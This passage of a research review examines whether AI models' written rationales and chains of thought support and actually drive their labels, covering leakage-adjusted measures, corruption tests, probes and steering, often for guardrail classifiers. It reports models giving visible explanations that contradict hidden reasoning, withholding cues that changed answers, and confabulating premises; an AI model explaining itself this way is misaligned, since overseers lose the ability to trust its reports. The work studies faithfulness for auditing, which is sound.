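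Some flags are also open to dispute. A user asked gpt-oss-120b whether a mission should speed up drilling that would probably kill any organisms near the site. The model considered adding a general statement about ethics, settled on "a brief refusal", and gave one. The scanner flagged this as abandonment because the general statement was missing. But if the label is "answer" or "refuse", the refusal follows from the reasoning. Gemini's answer to a question about some build-system code is a clearer failure. Its summarised reasoning ended by favouring "evaluation" as the source, but it chose "pretraining".

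An auditor who cares about labels should therefore count reversals, where the reasoning supports the opposite label, separately from thin or missing reasoning. The decision entailment score for guardrail models is also based on the narrower question of whether the label follows from the text.

### Right and wrong labels on mammograms

A label can follow from its rationale and still be wrong, so some researchers check whether it is correct as well as whether it follows. Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, gave breast X-rays to four small models that accept images. The models had to choose a breast density category or a BI-RADS category, which radiologists use to decide on follow-up. The researchers prompted the models to answer first, then give a confidence score for each option, then explain the answer in one sentence,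 so the explanations are post-hoc.

A rule-based program worked out which category each explanation pointed to. The researchers then sorted the cases by whether the label and the explanation were each correct:

| | Explanation correct | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Label correct** | A | B |
| **Label wrong** | C | D |

On the BI-RADS task, D was the largest group for every model, from 56% of cases for MedGemma-4B to 92% for Qwen2-VL-7B. Group A made up 3 to 34%. The models did better on breast density, with 32 to 48% in A and 52 to 67% in D. Group C, where the explanation was right and the label wrong, stayed below 5% throughout.

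Nam and colleagues conclude that labels and explanations mostly agree, even if they are often wrong together. The sorting does not quite establish this, because it compares the label and the explanation with the correct answer, not with each other. If the correct category is 0, a label of 2 with an explanation that points to 1 also falls into D. The program's reading of the explanations matched a human annotator's in 81% of 120 sampled cases, and an error rate of about one in five is too high to conclude much about groups as small as C.

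Accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model's explanation supports its label, as one mammogram shows. The correct category was 0 (more imaging needed). InternVL3-8B chose 0, but its explanation described the breast as normal, which is category 1. MedGemma also described the breast as normal and chose 1. InternVL3-8B therefore scores higher on accuracy for this case, even though only MedGemma's label follows from its explanation.

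The sorting also missed InternVL's contradiction, apparently because the explanation named category 0 as well as describing a normal breast. An auditor therefore has to check whether the findings justify the category, not only whether the category named in the rationale matches the label.

An explanation can support a label but leave out what influenced it. MedGemma changed 77% of its BI-RADS answers, and InternVL 57%, when researchers shuffled the answer options and added filler ones. An explanation that discusses only breast tissue can support whichever answer the model gives without mentioning that the layout of the options affected that answer.

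### When the hidden reasoning and the visible explanation differ

Reasoning models often produce two rationales, a hidden chain of thought and a visible explanation that comes after it. An auditor has to decide which of them to compare with the label. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?*, compared the two in small versions of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, with GPT-4.1-mini as the grading model. They looked for these faults:

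- self-disagreement, where the hidden reasoning reaches one answer and the model outputs another
- post-hoc rationalization, where both reach the same answer but the visible explanation does not match the hidden reasoning
- withholding, where neither text mentions a cue that changed the answer

In an example of self-disagreement, the hidden reasoning for a mathematics problem ended with the answer 70, but the model's final answer was 777. In an example of rationalization, Qwen3-0.6B's hidden reasoning included a statement that it was guessing, but its visible explanation for choosing option C was confident and well organised. Someone who read only the visible explanation would find that C followed from it.

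The smallest models, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B and Qwen3-0.6B, gave self-contradictory responses more than 30% of the time. Yang and colleagues measured this only on cases where the model had already changed its answer in response to a cue or a different setting. Conflict is most likely in those cases, so the figure is not the models' rate on ordinary questions.

They also asked models to stay within a token budget, as developers sometimes do to save money. The hidden reasoning fell from 78% of Qwen3-8B's output to 33%, and the model more often withheld what had influenced its answers. Short budgets may therefore leave an auditor with less of the text most likely to reveal a mismatch. However, the researchers also cut off each response at the model's average length for that task, so some of the changed answers may come from unfinished reasoning.

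### Rationales that restate the label

The main objection to measuring support alone is that a rationale can support its label just by repeating it, which is the simplest form of label leakage. For example, "This request is safe, so the label is safe" is consistent but gives no reason for the label.

In *FRAME*, Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022) tested measures of consistency between rationales and labels. They needed a rationale whose correct score was known in advance, so they used the label itself, because nothing is more consistent with a label than the same label. Their first requirement for a good measure is that it gives this bare label the highest score. That is a sensible way to calibrate a measure of consistency, but it means that a rationale can get the highest score without explaining anything. Chan and colleagues write that such measures cannot fully capture either faithfulness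 or plausibility.

Good rationales reveal their labels too, so deleting every rationale that does so would not solve the problem. For example, a reader told that a process is a running program, and that closing one harms nobody, can infer "safe" without seeing the question. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimated that human explanations give away the answer about 97% of the time on e-SNLI and 85% of the time on CoS-E, a set of common-sense questions. They wanted to know what a rationale contributes besides the label, and they do not consider this leakage a fault in itself.

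### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Simulatability is how much a rationale helps an observer predict the model's label. Hase and colleagues trained a language model, T5, to be the observer, and had it predict each label from the input alone, from the rationale alone, and from both together. Let s equal 1 if the observer predicts the model's label correctly from the text in brackets and 0 if it does not, with x for the input and r for the rationale:

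- gain for one item = s(x, r) − s(x)
- an item leaks if s(r) = 1
- LAS = ½ × (average gain over items that do not leak + average gain over items that leak)

Subtracting s(x) removes credit for labels the observer could have guessed without a rationale. Giving the two groups equal weight in the average stops the leaking items from dominating the score because there are more of them.

In this invented example, a guardrail labels 100 prompts and 80 of its rationales leak:

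| Group | Items | Correct from the input alone | Correct from input and rationale | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 56 (70%) | 80 (100%) | +30 points |
| Not leaking | 20 | 14 (70%) | 12 (60%) | −10 points |
| All | 100 | 70 (70%) | 92 (92%) | +22 points |

The rationales seem to help by 22 points overall, but those that don't give away the label mislead the observer. LAS is (30 − 10) ÷ 2 = 10 points.

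The adjustment made a large difference. One of Hase and colleagues' models generated its e-SNLI explanations without being given the label. With these explanations, the observer predicted 93.7% of the model's labels correctly, yet the LAS score was −15.8, because the explanations that did not leak the label tended to mislead the observer. A model of the same design that was given the label before explaining it scored 4.3, the same as the human explanations. This fits Ye and Durrett's finding that InstructGPT's explanations entailed its answers more often when it answered first.

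LAS limits the reward for restating a label but does not remove it. In the invented example, all 80 leaking rationales could read "the answer is safe" or "the answer is unsafe", and the leaking group would still gain 30 points. The score is also undefined if every rationale leaks, because one of the averages then has no items.

The test for leakage is also unreliable. The first three authors acted as the observer for 600 items, and they could predict the label from 87 of the 214 rationales that T5 had classed as not leaking. Their gains for individual items correlated only 0.29 with T5's.

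Asking people to rate the rationales may not help. Crowd workers' ratings did not follow LAS scores, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the rationale revealed the label. People may be rating rationales highly for restating the label, or they may prefer rationales with a clear conclusion.

All of this concerns labels for the original input. A more demanding test is whether a rationale also helps an observer predict labels for changed inputs.

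### Disturbing the label and the rationale together

Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, asked whether a model's label and rationale are connected inside the model. They trained T5 to output both, and used two tests:

- Robustness equivalence: add increasing amounts of random noise to the model's numerical representation of the input, and check whether the label and the rationale break down at about the same point.
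- Feature importance agreement: find the input words that most affect the label, hide them, retrain the model, and check whether its rationales get worse than they do when random words are hidden. Then repeat the test in the other direction, starting from the words that most affect the rationale.

One CoS-E question was what people eating a hamburger with friends are trying to do. With little noise, T5 answered "have fun" and gave a relevant reason. At a noise level of 20, it produced neither a proper answer nor a proper reason. Across the CoS-E questions, accuracy also fell most sharply between levels 15 and 20, and rationale quality was lowest at 20. The models also passed the feature importance test on every dataset.

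Unlike LAS, these tests can detect when a model writes a suitable rationale by a process unconnected with its label. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe the properties they tested as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Passing the noise test is especially weak evidence, because enough noise will ruin both the label and the rationale even if they have nothing in common except the input. Both tests require access to the model, so an auditor with only stored transcripts can't use them.

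Another weakness of their score for rationale quality is that it mixes how well a rationale supports the model's label with whether that label is correct. The score measures how much more accurate an observer becomes after seeing the rationale, but it judges accuracy against the correct label instead of the model's own. They used the correct label because heavy noise reduced the model's own answers to nonsense. As a result, a rationale that properly supports a wrong label lowers the score.

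Another of their experiments shows why an observer should be given the input. An observer trained on CoS-E chose the right answer 84.8% of the time from human rationales alone and 90.4% when it was also given the questions. On a version with more answer options, the figures were 68.6% and 80.8%. People who write rationales such as "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" expect the reader to know the question.

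### Measuring what the rationale adds

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, dealt with restatement by making it the baseline. For each question, they combined the input and the label into a sentence that gives no reason. If the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh and the label is "refrigerator", the sentence is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." REV measures how much more the real rationale tells an observer about the label:

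REV = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b)

Here b is the empty sentence, r is the rationale and y is the label. Two trained observers give the probability of the label, g with the rationale and g′ without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that g′ gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.50 from the empty sentence alone, and g gives it 0.90 when the input includes the rationale that cold slows spoilage. With natural logarithms, REV is log(0.90 ÷ 0.50), or about 0.59. A rationale that adds nothing scores 0, and one that favours another answer scores below 0.

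On ECQA, a set of common-sense questions with detailed human explanations, REV gave the empty sentences low scores, while LAS gave them high scores. In 80% of cases, REV also matched human judgments of whether a GPT-3 rationale supported its label. LAS gave 56% of these rationales a score of zero, perhaps only because the observer could already predict the label from the question.

REV does not measure whether the label or the rationale is true. When Chen and colleagues applied it to the chains of thought of two older models, LaMDA had a higher average score than GPT-3 (0.99 versus 0.92), although it answered fewer questions correctly (59% versus 77%). An auditor interested in support should want this, because a wrong label can follow from the reasons given for it.

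A more serious problem is that the empty sentence contains the label, and REV works only if the observer can't confidently predict the label from that sentence. When every item has the same few possible labels, the observer can learn to do so, and the rationale then adds nothing. This may partly explain why human explanations scored 0.79 on ECQA but only 0.08 on e-SNLI, where the empty sentence states that one sentence implies or contradicts the other. Chen and colleagues attribute the low score to explanations that follow a template. Guardrails, with labels such as "safe" and "unsafe", would have the same problem.

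Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, therefore tried to train an observer to ignore leakage. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a small, simple model to predict labels from the rationales alone, and find the words it relies on most. Such a model can barely reason, so these words probably give the label away.
2. Have another model rewrite those words to suit each possible label, leaving the rest of the rationale mostly unchanged.
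3. Train an observer on all the versions while keeping the original label, and penalise it for relying on anything that differs between them.
4. Compare its predictions with those of an observer that sees only the question.

The score is the average of log p(y | x, r) − log p₀(y | x), where p comes from the trained observer and p₀ from the one without rationales.

They tested it on StrategyQA with human rationales, the same rationales followed by the answer, sentences that merely turn the question and answer into a statement, and the bare answer ("The answer is True"). A good measure should give the first two similar scores and place the others well below them:

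| Measure | Human rationale | Human rationale plus answer | Question and answer restated | Bare answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |

The scales differ, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. Only RORA ranks the rationales as intended. REV scores the bare answer highest and the human rationale lowest. REV also produced a sensible ranking on ECQA, where each question has its own answer options, which supports the idea that small fixed sets of labels cause it to fail. RORA's scores for individual model-written rationales correlated with human ratings at 0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV.

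RORA treats the bare answer in the opposite way to what Chan and colleagues require. The disagreement is about what support should mean. The bare answer deserves full marks if support means only that the label does not conflict with the text, but almost none if the text has to give reasons. The second meaning is more useful to someone appealing against a verdict.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that RORA does not check whether a rationale is true or consistent. RORA also may not reliably distinguish a leaked label from a good reason. In a guardrail's rationales, "harms nobody" would often accompany the label "safe", so the small model might treat it as leakage, even though it is the reason for the label. The method also needs a large collection of rationales to train on, whereas Santano's scanner can assess a single transcript.

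### Support without faithfulness, and faithfulness without support

LAS, REV and RORA all use separate models that are given the text but not the computation behind it. Removing leakage helps these measures detect whether the text gives real reasons for the label, but not whether the model that chose the label used those reasons.

An explanation can therefore support a label without being faithful. In the example from Yang and colleagues, Qwen3-0.6B's visible explanation supported option C, but the model wrote in its hidden reasoning that it had guessed. If that was true, the explanation did not describe how it chose C.

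A rationale can also be faithful without supporting its label. "I am guessing C" may accurately describe how a model chose its answer, but it gives no reason to prefer C to B. Similarly, a guardrail could write "the input has a trusted-user tag, so I will label it safe". That rationale would be faithful if the tag decided the label, but it would not support "safe", because a trusted user can still make a dangerous request. An auditor who asked only about support would fail this rationale and pass one that omitted the tag's influence and gave a good argument about computing instead.

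## Does the label depend on the reasoning written before it?

Researchers can test dependence more directly than faithfulness, because they can edit a chain of thought and ask the model for its label again. In a corruption test, they truncate, alter or replace the chain but keep the question the same. Suppose a guardrail writes "A process is a running program, and closing one harms nobody" and then labels the question about killing a process "safe". If it still outputs "safe" after a researcher deletes that sentence, it did not need the sentence to reach the label.

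A model's chain of reasoning is *idle* if the label would be the same whatever the chain contained. It is *redundant* if it would lead the model to the label, but the question alone would too. Deleting the chain leaves the label unchanged in both cases, so the model may have used the chain even if the label does not change.

### Four corruption tests

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced four corruption tests that later studies have adapted. They used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions:

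- Early answering: cut the chain off after each sentence and ask for the answer.
- Adding mistakes: replace one sentence with a wrong version written by another model, let the original model continue from there, and ask for the answer.
- Paraphrasing: have another model reword the beginning of the chain, let the original model continue, and compare accuracy.
- Filler tokens: replace the chain with rows of dots and compare accuracy.

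In one question, 30% of "Huhulians" own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its written reasoning, it calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. Its answer therefore depended on the figure in its reasoning, even though the question still gave the correct figure.

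The filler-token and paraphrasing tests check whether a chain improves answers for reasons other than its stated content. A longer text gives a model more computation before it answers, whatever the text says. A model could also use its choice of words to encode information that a human reader would miss. Filler dots did not raise accuracy and paraphrasing hardly lowered it, so neither explanation fitted this model.

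Zaman and Srivastava and *CASE* (2026) use later versions of the filler-token test that count changed labels instead of measuring the change in accuracy. Many labels can change without affecting accuracy if as many become correct as become incorrect, so these scores are not comparable with the 2023 results.

### The early answering curve

Early answering produces a curve that shows how often the model already gives its final label after each sentence. In this invented example, a guardrail has written 100 chains of four sentences each:

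| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same label as with the full chain | 60% | 60% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| Gap to 100% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 10% | 0% |

Lanham and colleagues summarise the curve by the area above it. Each sentence is a quarter of the chain, so the area is a quarter of the sum of the average gaps between neighbouring points:

area = ¼ × (0.40 + 0.35 + 0.20 + 0.05) = 0.25

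If the guardrail always gave its final label without any of the chain, and kept to it after every sentence, the area would be 0. Larger areas mean that the label depended more on the chain. Lanham and colleagues calculated the area separately for chains of each length, then averaged the results according to how common each length was. They did the same for added mistakes:

| Question set | Area, early answering | Area, added mistakes | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
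|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (mixed exams) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

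The written reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the three school science sets. Reasoning can also influence labels without making them more accurate. On LogiQA, it had a large influence but raised accuracy by only one point, and on HellaSwag it lowered accuracy by about five points.

The last part of the curve is hard to interpret because, according to Lanham and colleagues, the model almost always stated its answer in the final steps of the chain. Cutting off the last sentence may therefore remove the label itself as well as a reason for it. A model that only copied "the correct answer is choice (D)" from the chain would still appear to depend on its reasoning.

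### Model size and accuracy

Lanham and colleagues also compared how often models of different sizes give the same answer with and without a chain, which is the first point on the curve. On seven of the eight question sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, larger models gave the same answer more often, especially when the sums were easy. Lanham and colleagues suggested that people who need faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model.

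Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with three families of openly available models. They pointed out that a weak model may give the same answer twice only because it favours a particular letter. If it always chooses A, its chain will never appear to matter. They therefore divided the measure by an estimate of this bias:

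- same-answer rate = share of questions with the same answer with and without a chain
- letter bias = share of questions on which the model, without a chain, chooses the same letter after the options are shuffled
- normalised score = same-answer rate ÷ letter bias

A high score is meant to indicate unfaithfulness. Accuracy explained almost none of the variation in scores before the adjustment (R² = 0.025) but most of it afterwards (R² = 0.74), with more accurate models appearing less faithful. Bentham and colleagues doubted that a score so strongly correlated with accuracy could be a good measure of faithfulness. They also suggested that capable models may store the information from a chain of thought in their weights and use it without writing it out, a possibility that the unlearning test later examined.

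The normalisation probably creates part of this correlation. These are invented figures for two models answering questions with four options:

| Model | Same-answer rate | Letter bias | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses A | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| Usually knows the answer | 90% | 25% | 3.6 |

After shuffling, the correct option keeps its letter about a quarter of the time, so a model that knows the answer will have a letter bias near 25%. This raises its score regardless of how it uses its chain, which makes the 0.74 weaker evidence against the original measure than it seems. The simpler objection still applies, because a model that can answer an easy question without a chain will usually give the same answer with one, whether or not it uses the chain.

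The findings about size only partly replicated. Larger Llama 2 models depended less on their chains of thought, on both versions of the measure. But on addition, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answers most often for both two-digit and three-digit numbers. If difficulty had an effect, the model size at which answers changed most often should have differed between the two.

More recent evidence instead links unfaithful reasoning to wrong answers. Angdembay and colleagues found that 69% of the reasoning chains that human annotators marked unfaithful led to wrong answers. Using only whether the answer was wrong to identify unfaithful chains gave an AUC of 0.696, at least as high as that of any purpose-built measure they tested. AUC is the probability that a measure ranks a random unfaithful chain as more suspicious than a random faithful one, so 0.5 is chance. The purpose-built measures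 scored between 0.63 and 0.67 for correct answers, but none was detectably better than chance for wrong answers. Annotators may find it easier to spot bad reasoning when the answer is wrong, which could explain part of the difference.

### Why classification is a hard case

Many classification tasks are easy enough for a model to do without writing anything first. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers that tested models with and without a chain of thought. On average, the chain of thought raised performance by 14.2 points in symbolic reasoning, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. In all other categories combined, average performance was 56.8 with it and 56.1 without.

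Their own tests of 14 models showed the same pattern. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the improvement came from questions where the question or the model's output contained an equals sign. The chain mainly helped models carry out calculations, where each written result feeds into the next, and deciding whether a post is hateful seldom involves such steps.

Some classification tasks require substantial reasoning, such as the questions about legal arguments that Sprague and colleagues list among their exceptions. Applying a moderation policy with several conditions and exceptions might require it too. Sprague and colleagues studied models that were prompted to reason, before developers began training models specifically for it. They measured accuracy, so their results do not show whether the written reasoning influenced the labels.

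Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, measured that influence on common-sense, law-school and science questions, among others. They recorded each model's answer before and after its chain, and also tracked its confidence along the way:

confidence after step i = P(final answer | question, steps 1 to i)

If the chain of reasoning guides the model to its answer, the probability of that answer should change as the steps accumulate. If the chain only follows an answer the model was already likely to give, the probability should start high and stay there.

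One study compared instruction-tuned models, which developers train to follow requests, with two reasoning models and three distilled models, which learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's output. The distilled models changed their initial answer 65% of the time, compared with 25% for the instruction-tuned models and 24% for the reasoning models. When the reasoning models changed an answer, they were more likely than the instruction-tuned models to correct a mistake.

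Confidence stayed mostly flat across the reasoning steps in the instruction-tuned models, except on difficult science questions. It rose in the distilled models, often sharply at the last step. Lewis-Lim and colleagues take this rise as a sign that the distilled models needed the whole chain of reasoning. But if the last step states the answer, confidence would jump there even if the earlier steps had contributed little.

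An unchanged answer does not prove that the reasoning had no effect. A model may consider an alternative, reject it and return to its first answer. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, showed marked shifts in confidence during its reasoning even when its answer stayed the same.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also added hints to the questions. In two of the distilled models, chains that never mentioned the hint often raised the probability of the hinted answer step by step. In the reasoning models, confidence in the hinted answer was high throughout, even when the chain acknowledged the hint. Checking whether a chain mentioned the hint therefore did not show whether the chain had guided the answer.

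### A guardrail trained with and without reasoning

Na argues that guardrails reach a verdict before they reason. The two guardrails with almost identical F1 scores were versions of Llama-3.2-1B trained on 127,465 examples, one to reason first and the other to write only the verdict. With T5 as the base model, training on the reasoning chains lowered F1 from 80.02 to 72.97.

Na reports two further results as evidence that the verdict comes before the reasoning. Writing new chains changed the majority verdict on only about 5% of inputs. Na also used a linear probe, which combines the numbers in a model's internal state into a single score. Na fitted the probe to the state at the verdict, then applied it to earlier points in the chain. The probe's average confidence that the input was harmful was about 0.67 both early in the chain and at the verdict. Na concludes that the guardrail fixes its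 verdict before writing the chain, which only justifies it.

These results do not show that the guardrail ignores its chain, because a guardrail whose verdict depends entirely on its chain could produce them too. Such a guardrail might write a chain and then copy its verdict from the last sentence, without consulting the input again. If it wrote equally good chains every time, its F1 score could match that of a guardrail without reasoning. New chains would usually reach the same verdict, and a probe might detect early on the conclusion it was going to write. Replacing the last sentence could still reverse the verdict.

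The resampling figure also does not show how often individual chains disagree. If each of five new chains independently had a 20% chance of giving the opposite verdict, the majority would change only about 6% of the time. Similarly, the probe's average would stay at 0.67 if increases in confidence on some inputs were offset by decreases on others. The early reading was also taken after the guardrail had started writing, so it does not show what the guardrail would have decided without a chain.

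Na also argues from information theory that a guardrail's chain cannot contain any information about the correct verdict that the input lacks, because the guardrail generates the chain from the input. Na concedes that this argument does not cover computation. Working out a long sum on paper adds no information, but it can be the only way someone gets the answer.

Another of Na's results is weak evidence that the verdict depends on the chain. The reasoning guardrail's confidence in its verdicts was usually close to 0 or 1, as one would expect if the chain had already stated the conclusion. This made it hard to set a strict threshold. When Na allowed only 1% of harmless inputs to be flagged, the guardrail caught 10.1% of the harmful ones, compared with 44.8% for a smaller classifier that did not reason. However, the two systems had different architectures, and training alone can make a model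 overconfident.

The equal F1 scores support Na's practical conclusion that writing a reasoning chain did not make this guardrail more accurate on the standard tests. To find out whether the verdict depended on the chain, Na would have had to delete the chain or replace it with one arguing for the opposite verdict.

### Decoding and steering the label before the chain

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) made those changes to the chain and also used probes in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. They tested five small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families on four tasks with two possible labels: deciding whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a statement followed from a description, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sports was plausible.

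Their probe works as follows:

1. Record the model's internal state at the last token before it starts its chain.
2. Average the states for questions it goes on to answer "yes", and do the same for "no".
3. Subtract the second average from the first, which gives a direction from "no" to "yes".
4. For a new question, measure how closely the state before the chain points in that direction.

The researchers randomised which option was A and which was B, so the probe could not succeed by detecting a preference for a letter. This table gives its AUC, followed by how often the label changed when the researchers replaced the chain with dots or with a slightly altered chain that implied the opposite label. The ranges cover the five models:

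| Task | Probe AUC | Label changed, chain deleted | Label changed, chain contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

On anachronisms, the model's state before the chain of thought predicted the label almost perfectly, and deleting the chain seldom changed the label. But a chain that contradicted the label reversed it more than half the time in every model. So although the models could label the sentence without a chain, the chain's content often affected the label when one was present.

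On social acceptability, the probe did equally well but contradictory chains had much less effect, so the label depended less on the reasoning. Each percentage is based on only 50 questions that the model had originally answered correctly, so small differences may be due to chance.

The deletion results also depend on the prompt. On logical deduction, Qwen 2.5 3B was right 72.4% of the time without a chain and 83.2% with one, yet deleting its chain changed none of the 50 labels. In the deletion test, the prompt still included worked examples with full reasoning, which the test without a chain left out. Cox and colleagues think those examples probably made the questions easier.

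They tested whether the direction they had identified could change the answer by adding it to the model's internal state while it wrote, pushing towards the wrong label, a method called steering. They compared this with equally large pushes in random directions at right angles to the first. Steering reversed labels more often than random pushes did, by a wide margin for most combinations of model and task. Random pushes also reversed many labels, levelling off at around 50%, which is what guessing would produce with two labels.

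When steering succeeded, the models wrote different kinds of bad reasoning. One model originally judged a sentence about Lionel Messi implausible. After steering, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation, because the model invents a premise that supports the label. They use the term non-entailment when the label doesn't follow from the reasoning, as when a model correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

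A grading model, GPT-5-mini, classified the steered responses. It graded a sample of 200 twice, and the two rounds agreed on 81.5% of the responses. In the first round, it classed 47 as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment, 108 as incoherent (both false premises and a conclusion that did not follow), and 5 as sound. Incoherent reasoning was thus more common than either predicted pattern, and it became more frequent as the steering got stronger. Some of the reversed labels may therefore be due to general damage from the steering.

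Cox and colleagues argue that the non-entailment cases are evidence against steering changing the label through the written reasoning, because the label changed while the reasoning still supported the original one. But they kept steering while the model wrote its answer, so the steering may have changed the answer directly. They acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the answer begins. In the confabulation cases, the reasoning changed along with the label, so the changed reasoning may well have led to the new label.

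The experiment gave a different result with gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model. The probe was much less accurate on every task except anachronisms, and steering reversed hardly any more labels than random pushes did. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models determine more of the answer while writing the chain. Steering failed even on anachronisms, where the probe's AUC exceeded 0.9, so a direction in a model's internal state can predict the label without controlling it.

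### Testing individual steps

A model may depend on some sentences in its chain and not on others. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, test each sentence separately and combine the results into one score:

- necessity = share of sentences whose removal changes the label
- sufficiency = share of sentences that produce the same label when the model sees no other part of the chain
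- score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

For example, suppose a chain has six sentences. Removing two of them changes the label, and one is enough to produce the label alone. Necessity is 0.33 and sufficiency is 0.17, so the score is 0.33 × 0.83, or about 0.28. The method requires only access to a model's outputs, so Basu and Chakraborty could test commercial models. These are some of their results for labelling film reviews as positive or negative:

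| Model | Necessity | Sufficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 0.000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 0.013 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8% | 96.7% | 0.004 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 0.222 |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 0.869 |

They call GPT-5.4's reasoning "decorative" on this task. But the model sees the review in the sufficiency test, so if the review is "very, very slow", GPT-5.4 can label it negative whatever sentence accompanies it. A sufficiency of 98.2% may therefore show only that the task is easy.

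The figures for o4-mini are more doubtful. With only two labels, guessing would match the original label about half the time, but o4-mini matched it in 1.6% of the sufficiency tests. The most likely explanation is that the program reading the answers often failed to find a label and counted this as a change, which would also inflate necessity. Basu and Chakraborty had already found a similar error, in which their program misread Claude's labels for news topics. Correcting it reduced necessity from 73% to 3.5%.

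They credit reinforcement learning for the high scores of o4-mini and the DeepSeek-R1 models. But the R1 models they tested were distilled versions, which learned to reason by imitation. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also found that distilled R1 models depended heavily on their chains of thought, while models trained to reason with reinforcement learning changed their answers about as rarely as instruction-tuned models. Both studies suggest that training affects how much a model depends on its reasoning, but together they do not support reinforcement learning as the explanation.

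Basu and Chakraborty got a more useful result for classification from short reviews they wrote themselves. When a review contained one clear cue, removing a sentence from the model's reasoning changed the label 8% of the time for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 3% for Claude. When it contained conflicting cues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story, the rates were 28% and 35%. A guardrail's reasoning may likewise affect its label most on borderline prompts, which make up only part of an ordinary test set.

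Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *FACT-E*, examine how the steps relate to one another. Their method cuts a chain at some point and has a model write an alternative ending that contains a deliberate error. The model then compares the two endings:

- F = share of comparisons in which it prefers the original ending
- C = its average confidence, over repeated trials, that the chain leads to the correct answer, with "no" judgements counted as 0
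- overall score = F × C

If the model chooses the original ending in 80% of comparisons and C is 0.90, the chain scores 0.72. The comparison is meant to counter a model's tendency to rate its own writing highly, since a model wrote both endings. Sun and colleagues report that choosing chains by this score improved accuracy on mathematics and common-sense questions. They call F faithfulness, but it measures whether the steps fit together. A well-argued chain would score highly even if it had no effect on the label.

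Jia and colleagues come closer to measuring dependence. They block parts of attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier text, and measure how much the probabilities of the possible answers change. This avoids putting dots or altered sentences into the chain, but the model was not trained with blocked attention either. To measure sufficiency, they give the chain to a separate model and measure how uncertain it remains about the answer.

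### Telling an idle chain from a redundant one

Removing one sentence at a time cannot identify a redundant chain, because two independent routes to a label are enough to reduce necessity to zero. Basu and Chakraborty argue that it can, because removing one sentence would disrupt at most 1/k of a model's k independent routes. They infer that GPT-5.4, with a necessity of 0.1%, would need 1,000 separate routes, which is implausible. But if either "a process is a running program" or "the user wants to close a frozen application" would lead a guardrail to answer "safe", removing one leaves the other, and the label stays the same. The guardrail may also reach the label from the question alone, which is never removed.

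Separating the two cases requires changes that set the chain and the question against each other. *CASE* uses a pair of such tests. One changes the chain while keeping the question, and the other changes the question while keeping the chain. The expected results are as follows:

| Change | Idle chain | Redundant chain | Needed chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the chain | Same label | Same label | Label often changes |
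| Keep the question, argue for the opposite label | Same label | Label may change | Label usually changes |
| Keep the chain, use a question with the opposite label | Label follows the question | Label may follow the chain | Label usually follows the chain |
| Keep the chain, remove the question | Label is no better than a guess | Same label | Same label |

The altered chains should not state a label, or the test could pick up the effect of the stated label instead of the effect of the reasons. Cox and colleagues left labels out of their contradictory chains, so their results for anachronisms are good evidence that the models could use the content of a chain even when they did not need it.

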